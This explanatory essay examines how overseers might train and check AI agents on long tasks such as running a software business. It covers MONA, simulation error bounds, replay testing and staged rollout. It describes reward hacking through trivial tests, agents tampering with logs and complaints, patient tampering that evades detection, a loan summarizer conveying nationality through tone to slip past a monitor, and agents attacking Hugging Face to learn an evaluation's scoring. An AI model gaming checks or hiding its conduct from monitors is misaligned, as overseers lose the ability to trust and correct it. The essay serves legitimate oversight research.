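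He also argued that a year is not very far from a month, because going from one second to one month covers about six powers of ten, and going from one month to two years adds only about one more. This is reasonable for skills that work the same way at any length. It is less convincing for a subscription business, where the first annual renewals fall due after a year and a model trained only on the first month would never have encountered one.

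Their other main disagreement was about which rule is easier to learn. Ngo pointed out that models early in training are bad at fooling people and may not have a concept of reward, but they constantly see people's instructions. So they might learn to care about what people want before they can learn to manipulate grades. Christiano replied that models were already responding to quirks in how people graded them.

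Recent models seem to fit Christiano's description better on this point. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to find out how an evaluation was scored, so they had a concept of a grader. Today's models are also trained on a great deal of text about AI training before they receive any reward. This doesn't show that they all care more about their scores than their instructions, but developers can no longer assume that models are unaware of their scores.

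Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment supports Ngo on the value of later checks, because people rated the worse assistant much lower once they learned what they had bought. But the assistant's developers had not spent years adjusting it to pass the later check.

By the end of the exchange, both researchers agreed that the central question was how models generalize. Christiano suspected that they did not disagree much about the probabilities.

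### AI with only short-term goals

Perhaps developers could avoid the problem by never giving an AI a long plan. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that AI will have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks. They think extra thinking power helps much less with long-term planning because the world is so unpredictable. As evidence, they point out that chief executives score only moderately above average on tests of cognitive ability. People could therefore do the long-term planning themselves and use AI systems with short-term goals, whose work they can check. In the software business, one agent might write code and another design advertisements, while a person chose the product and the price.

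Christiano agreed about the advantage in short tasks but thought the evidence about executives was weak, because companies choose their leaders imperfectly and good leaders draw on years of experience that an intelligence test does not measure. Another critic argued that some advantages accumulate despite the unpredictability, since a company that gains money and technology this year can use them to gain more next year. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, a simple fixed policy beat every AI model at running a company for 500 days, which gives Barak and Edelman some support. But METR has found that the length of task AI can complete is growing roughly tenfold a year, so any limit on AI's usefulness for longer work may change.

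Christiano mainly replied that short-term training could produce an AI with long-term goals even if nobody wanted one. He imagined an AI that writes code for a business. Its developers could judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its choices. Or they could run the code and reward the AI for good results in the first hour, such as low costs and happy users. He expected many developers to choose the second method, because running code is a very good way to test it. MONA, a training method covered in the next section, is designed to avoid rewarding the AI for later results.

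Rewarding an AI for good results also rewards it for making the results look better than they are. It might delete complaints or alter error logs. If the developers discover this weeks later, when users stop coming back, they can label the incident as bad behavior and train the AI on it. The AI might then learn not to tamper with evidence, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that people will later discover. The second lesson would require it to think weeks ahead, even though its developers only wanted it to write good code.

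Suppose that out of 1,000 versions of the AI, 600 never tamper, 350 tamper whenever it would improve the first hour's results, and 50 tamper only when they expect that nobody will ever find out. An investigation a month later catches 90% of the 350, and the developers discard those versions. The share of versions that tamper falls from 40% to about 12%, but 50 of the 85 remaining tamperers are ones that tamper only when they expect never to be found out. After a second, equally effective investigation, about 8% of versions would still tamper, and nearly all of them would be of this kind.

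Real training adjusts one model instead of choosing among a thousand, but it can penalize only the tampering that somebody finds. The conclusion depends heavily on how often training produces patient tamperers. If it never does, discovering tampering late just makes the AI more honest. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. He gave a 25% chance that deceptive alignment would become a serious problem that simple fixes could not solve.

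Edelman, speaking only for himself, doubted that companies would let this happen. He argued that an AI that tampers hurts the company using it, as a dishonest worker or careless accounting does, and companies already spend money to prevent such harm. An AI would also have to hide its tampering almost perfectly, because even a few discoveries would alarm people. Christiano thought companies would probably adopt a real solution if it was fairly easy. If it wasn't, they could still quickly train away any problem common enough to cost them money, which might hide the remaining problems. Another commenter compared this to overusing antibiotics, which solves each immediate problem but can create a larger one later.

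To test whether training has made an AI more honest or just better at hiding its tampering, developers could keep one detection method out of training. Suppose they train the AI on tampering found in its logs but not on tampering found by phoning customers. If the phone calls also reveal less tampering after the training, the AI has probably become more honest. If they reveal as much as before, it has probably just learned to keep evidence out of its logs. The test works only if the AI can't guess that anyone will phone, and it becomes less useful each time the developers train on what the calls reveal.

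### A small number of expensive examples

Developers might not have to rely entirely on short episodes. One researcher has proposed training a model on many cheap, short examples and then correcting it with about 1,000 long ones that people have graded very carefully. With a budget of $2 million, each long example could cost $2,000, enough to pay an experienced software engineer for about ten hours. A company that could spare 100 skilled employees could have one of them spend five days on each example and finish all 1,000 in 50 days.

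In one version of the proposal, part of the grading model learns from hundreds of thousands of quick grades, and another part learns how careful grades differ from them. This could work well if the quick grades are consistently wrong in the same way. For example, 1,000 careful grades should be plenty to reveal that hurried reviewers always give too much credit to confident summaries. The proposal also makes sense if a model has already learned both what people want and what graders like, because the examples would only have to get it to use one of them. The researcher said that surprisingly few experiments had tested how many examples a model needs for a new kind of work.

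The proposal was about tasks with a lot of text, such as a large codebase. Ten hours is reasonable for reviewing one of those, but far too little for reviewing a full record of the software business. If the agent takes 20,000 steps in six months, a ten-hour review allows 1.8 seconds per step. Other models could summarize the record, as the researcher expected, but their mistakes would then affect the grades.

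The $2 million also does not cover running the businesses. Starting 1,000 businesses with $1,000 each would take another $1 million, or $100 million if each got the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave its shop. The company could run them all at once and have its results in six months, although businesses selling similar products would compete with one another. By then, if time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the newest models would have horizons about three times as long, and the examples would show an older model's mistakes.

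Christiano suggested that developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of plans that lasted a year. These would include real customers, competitors and delays, and nobody would have to wait for the results. But people made those plans, so the records would contain few of the mistakes peculiar to AI agents. A model may also have read how a well-known company's plan turned out, so it could appear to have good judgment when it was only remembering the outcome.

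If a kind of disaster happens in one plan out of 1,000, even 1,000 new examples have a 37% chance of missing it. Careful review also has limits, because a model could learn to do whatever would impress a reviewer who has ten hours.

Developers could get more from the money by choosing examples where the possible rules lead to different behavior. If pleasing the grader and doing a good job require different actions in 2% of plans, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 such plans. Developers could instead look for plans in which an agent has to report bad news, give up revenue to keep a promise to customers, or admit that an earlier decision was wrong.

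## Judging a plan in advance and rehearsing it at length

Overseers can read the agent's plan and judge whether its decisions are likely to work out, instead of inferring everything from short episodes. They can also rehearse the plan over months of simulated time, or start the real business on a small scale and expand it only while it is doing well.

### Scoring each step by where it seems to lead

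Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents on an overseer's judgment of each step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method works like this:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests.
2. An overseer predicts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, and rates it before seeing what it leads to. This rating is called foresight approval.
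3. Training makes the step more likely if it scored well. The score is the foresight approval plus any reward the step earned immediately, and nothing that happens later can change it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives a step credit for the rewards that follow it. If we ignore the discount that often applies to distant rewards, the two methods push step i toward a high value of:

Ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

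MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward for step i, T is the last step, and Aᵢ is the foresight approval for step i.

The difference matters when an early step can make later scores easier to earn. Suppose the agent designs a sales dashboard in week two, and overseers use it to grade the agent from then on. Ordinary training could reward a dashboard that defines an active customer as anyone who has ever logged in, because that would raise the later grades. Under MONA, those grades have no effect on how the agent learns to design dashboards. The agent benefits from the loose definition only if the overseers like it when they first see it.

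In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were almost impossible to fail. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned lower scores in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models' steps were rated in the same way, and the training differed only in whether the score for the code could affect how the model learned to write tests.

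A second experiment tested a fault that a monitor could not see. The model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model avoided the monitor's penalties but scored higher than cash flow alone would allow. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances as a concern. The MONA model did about as well as cash flow allowed, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its results.

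These tasks had only two steps, and the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was far weaker than today's best. MONA also does not help when a single step earns an undeserved score, as a misleading pricing page might from a hurried overseer. The agent still gains by persuading the overseer that a bad step is wise. And a model that learned to cheat elsewhere may keep cheating even though MONA does not reward it.

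The ratings also have to be predictions made without seeing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval for each loan summary on the decision a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. The agent learned to sway that model with its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer foresight approval to hindsight feedback for very capable future agents, even though hindsight feedback made Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants more honest.

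### What poor foresight costs

MONA can teach an agent only the kinds of plan that look good to its overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate what this might lose with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably have rated it badly.

In theory, MONA leads to the best possible plan if the overseer has perfect foresight. The overseer could also rate each step by how well they would do if they took over after it. If those ratings are accurate, the trained agent will do at least as well as the overseer would have. A mediocre manager could therefore train an agent to be better than they are, but only if they can accurately predict how their own decisions would turn out.

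Farquhar and colleagues used a simple game to test how less accurate foresight affects an agent. The agent has to push one box into a hole on a small board. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, then pushing both boxes in to score twice. The researchers calculated the ideal rating for each move, then added random errors. With accurate ratings, an agent trained on one step at a time behaved as they wanted. With larger errors, it often failed to finish, and it did well only if training also counted rewards from several later steps. But counting more steps made cheating more likely.

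Even with large errors, some number of steps gave good results without cheating. The researchers could find that number because they knew what cheating looked like in their game, but the overseers of a real business would have to guess the number.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal ratings in this game with ratings from a simple program that had learned to predict whether a move would lead to good behavior or cheating:

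| Training method | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal ratings | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned ratings, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are the original researchers' results, which Heath checked against their published data. The last row comes from a much shorter training run, about 1,500 steps compared with about a million, so more training might have produced a more useful agent or one that cheated. The lack of cheating is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely gets anything done has few chances to cheat.

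In the software business, poor foresight would do the most damage when two options are close. Suppose a free trial would earn $1,000 more than an annual discount, but the overseers' estimates of the difference have a typical error (one standard deviation) of $2,000. The overseers will then prefer the discount about 31% of the time. If they make the same mistake every time, the agent will learn it in training, and strict MONA won't use later sales figures to correct it.

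In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for AI systems of the time, because developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm. They proposed it for more capable systems whose plans people cannot check.

### How far ahead people and models can see

When overseers approve a plan in advance, their approval is only as reliable as their predictions, and few people have had their long-range predictions scored for accuracy. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy notes that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to judge true or false, and the information needed to check them may no longer exist.

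The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some forecasts that were precise enough to score. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these periods ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

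They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. The table uses their averages to show how much smaller the forecasters' error was than the error from giving every question the same probability, equal to how often such events turned out to happen:

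| Subject | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 56% smaller | 25% smaller |
| Changes to borders | 24% smaller | 28% smaller |

Specialist knowledge greatly improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not forecasts about borders, where the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of forecast became less accurate over longer periods, and the error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders. Someone who has run several subscription companies might likewise predict cancellations well but predict a rival's actions no better than anyone else. To find out, overseers would have to track how accurate that person's forecasts of each kind are.

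Tetlock and colleagues also found that averaging several people's forecasts, which overseers could do too, beat most of the individuals and helped most over 25 years. People tended to underestimate how risk builds up. A 20% risk over five years becomes 67% over 25 years if the risk stays constant, but people who started with an estimate of 10% or more usually raised it too little for the longer periods. An overseer could make the same mistake about a 5% monthly risk of losing the company's payment provider, which amounts to 26% over six months.

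The study included only 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. A forecast for a new business covers a much shorter period, but a business can change much faster than a border.

Evidence on models' foresight is mixed. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight inexpensive models a month of news and had them forecast elections, conflicts and economic events. The best setup, with GPT-5.6 terra, averaged 34% less error than a baseline that gave every question the same probability. But 17 of the 24 combinations of model and software did worse than this baseline, which had an unfair advantage because it was set using the fact that 20% of the events happened. Stronger models may do better.

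None of these forecasts was about a business project. The shop agent Luna did make a forecast about one, predicting an early profit, but that forecast was wrong.

### Errors in a longer simulation

Overseers who don't trust anyone's foresight can run the whole plan in a simulation, as Chen and colleagues did with their fictional software company. Mathematicians have worked out how far a simulation's estimate can be from the truth. The result, known as the simulation lemma, is:

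|V − V̂| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

V is what the agent's way of acting would earn on average in the real world, and V̂ is what it earns on average in the simulation. The agent can earn between 0 and 1 per step, and ε is the largest error in the simulated earnings for any one step. δ is the largest share of probability that the simulation assigns to the wrong next situation. For example, if customers have a 5% chance of leaving this week and the simulation uses 4%, δ is 1%. The discount γ reduces the weight of later earnings, and 1/(1 − γ) is the plan's effective length, which is 100 steps for a discount of 0.99.

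The first term grows in proportion to the plan's length, and the second grows with its square. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes that errors about what happens next are more serious than errors about rewards. A longer plan has more steps at which the simulation can go wrong, and each mistake can affect more later steps.

Suppose the real business earns $100 a day, but each day there is a 1% chance that something will end its sales for good, such as a ban from the only advertising platform that works. The simulation gets everything right except that it leaves out this risk:

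| Length of plan | Simulated earnings | Real earnings, on average | Gap | Gap if error grew with the square of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $1,400 | $1,299 | $101 | $105 |
| 28 days | $2,800 | $2,428 | $372 | $406 |
| 180 days | $18,000 | $8,278 | $9,722 | $16,290 |
| 360 days | $36,000 | $9,634 | $26,366 | $64,980 |

Doubling the plan's length from 14 to 28 days nearly quadruples the gap. The six-month plan is about 13 times as long as the two-week one, but its gap is 96 times as large. A short real trial would probably not reveal the problem, because the business has an 87% chance of getting through any given two weeks without trouble.

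The last column is too pessimistic for long plans, and for 360 days it gives a gap larger than everything the business could earn. Lobel and Parr (2024) explain why in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The old formula adds a new error at every step, even after the simulation and the real world no longer overlap. They instead tracked the remaining overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps, and proved the smallest limit on the gap that holds in every case. Their worst case has the same structure as the advertising ban. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), better mathematics cannot lower this limit, so further progress will have to come from building better simulations.

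Overseers can reduce the problem by using the simulation to predict only a final score between 0 and 1, such as whether the business is still running at the end. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that the error in such a score grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. With a 1% error per day, the estimate could be off by up to 14 percentage points after two weeks. After 100 days, the maximum error covers the score's full range, so the formula no longer guarantees anything.

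Simulation errors are a bigger problem when overseers choose between plans. If they simulate many plans and pick the one that scores best, it may have won because the simulation overestimated how well it would do. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen plan can fall short of the best one by up to twice the error limit for a single plan.

All these limits describe the worst case. A simulation that exaggerates both sign-ups and cancellations may give a good estimate of profit, because the errors partly cancel. But nobody knows δ for a real market, so overseers can't calculate how far off their own simulation might be.

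### Replaying real events

ReLiveGym replays real events instead of inventing a world. It uses news, market prices, company filings and social media posts from March 2026 onward, after the models' known training data ends. A simulated clock controls what the agent can see, and it moves forward only when the agent chooses to wait. The eight tasks last between two weeks and two months of simulated time. In one, the agent delivers a daily digest of popular posts. In another, it warns of sudden price moves in prediction markets, where people bet on real events.

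Long runs exposed faults that an afternoon's test could easily miss. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 delivered its digests normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to hand in the rest on the last day. On a task that involved copying company filings into a web application, GPT-5.6 terra got 23% of entries right and on time when it chose how long to sleep, and 83% when a fixed schedule woke it. Results also varied more between repeated runs of the same setup than between models or wake-up methods, so one rehearsal would be weak evidence of how the next run will go.

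Jin and colleagues tested only cheap models because running the strongest ones for simulated weeks cost too much. The routine tasks may already be easy for better models, since GPT-5.6 terra delivered every digest correctly under all three wake-up methods.

The agent's actions cannot change a replay, because everything in it has already happened. If an agent bought a huge number of shares in a replayed market, the next recorded price would be the same as if it had bought none. Jin and colleagues chose tasks where this matters little, such as watching, forecasting and reporting. Even in the task set at a brokerage, somebody else makes the trades, and the agent then places protective orders and deals with requests for funds.

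For the software business, a replay of last year could test whether the agent notices a payment outage, reads a rival's announcement correctly and keeps sending weekly reports in month five. It could not show how customers would react to the agent's prices, because last year's customers never saw them. Overseers could add simulated customers to the replay, but that would reintroduce the errors of a simulation.

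### Carrying out the plan in stages

The real world responds to what the agent does, so overseers can test the plan there in stages. In the first month, the agent might sell monthly subscriptions to 50 invited customers with a budget of $1,000. If that goes well, it could sell to 500 customers with a budget of $5,000 for the next two months, then open sales to everyone. Throughout, a person would approve contracts and mass emails, and overseers would check the agent's sales figures against the bank's records.

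Here is how this arrangement would deal with several possible harms:

| Harm | What the stages would do |
|---|---|
| The billing code charges customers twice | Bank records reveal it while at most 50 people are affected, and the company can refund them |
| The agent stops working in week five | An alarm goes off after two days without activity |
| Customers lose interest after four months | The first 50 start to leave while most later customers are still new, which gives some warning |
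| A rival cuts its prices once the business is large | Nothing shows until the last stage |
| The agent leaks customer data | The overseers may find out, but they can't undo it |
| Few customers would renew for a second year | The plan ends before anyone can tell |

Reviewing a plan in stages helps most with damage that builds up slowly. Suppose a fault costs $100 a day and is equally likely to begin at any point in a 180-day plan. With no reviews, it costs $9,000 on average. Monthly reviews that always catch it reduce this to $1,500, and reviews that each miss it 20% of the time reduce it to about $2,100. Reviews don't reduce damage that happens all at once, so the overseers need to approve irreversible steps before the agent takes them.

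Reviews can also stop good plans. If each of five monthly reviews has a 10% chance of wrongly closing a sound business, 59% of sound businesses will survive all five. The most successful run in Chen and colleagues' simulation spent heavily at first, so checking whether customers were staying might have been a fairer test than checking its cash. Wrongly pausing new spending also does less damage than wrongly closing the business.

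Jin and colleagues tried a version of early review. They started three copies of an agent, dropped poor performers on days 2 and 7, and each day used the work of whichever copy had done best so far. This improved average results in all six setups they tried for predicting which social media posts would become popular, and it cost about 1.6 times as much. Agents in that task often chose a bad routine at the start and kept it, so an early review could catch the problem. The method did not consistently help with warnings about price moves, where bad early routines were not the main difficulty. It would have missed the Claude Haiku failure, because that agent was still working normally on day 7.

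Limits on what the agent may do also leave gaps. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the same result can usually be achieved in many ways in the real world, so it is hard to list every dangerous action. An agent that may not send mass emails could make the same bad offer to each customer in the support chat. The researchers also note that fixing problems as they appear works only if people can notice a fault, design a repair and replace the agent before serious damage occurs. The company would need somebody who could run the business while the agent was switched off.

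Overseers who review each stage separately may also miss a harm that the agent has spread across several. In the loan experiment, the summary passed the monitor and the decision followed from the summary, but together they discriminated by nationality. A reviewer could test for this by changing one early detail, as the researchers did with nationality, and checking whether a later decision changes.

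How long each stage should last depends partly on how well the overseers can predict results. Before each stage, they could write down precise forecasts, such as an 80% chance that at least 40 of the first 50 customers will still be paying after three months, and score them later. If events they call 80% likely happen only half the time, the overseers should shorten the stages and be slower to train the agent on their approval.
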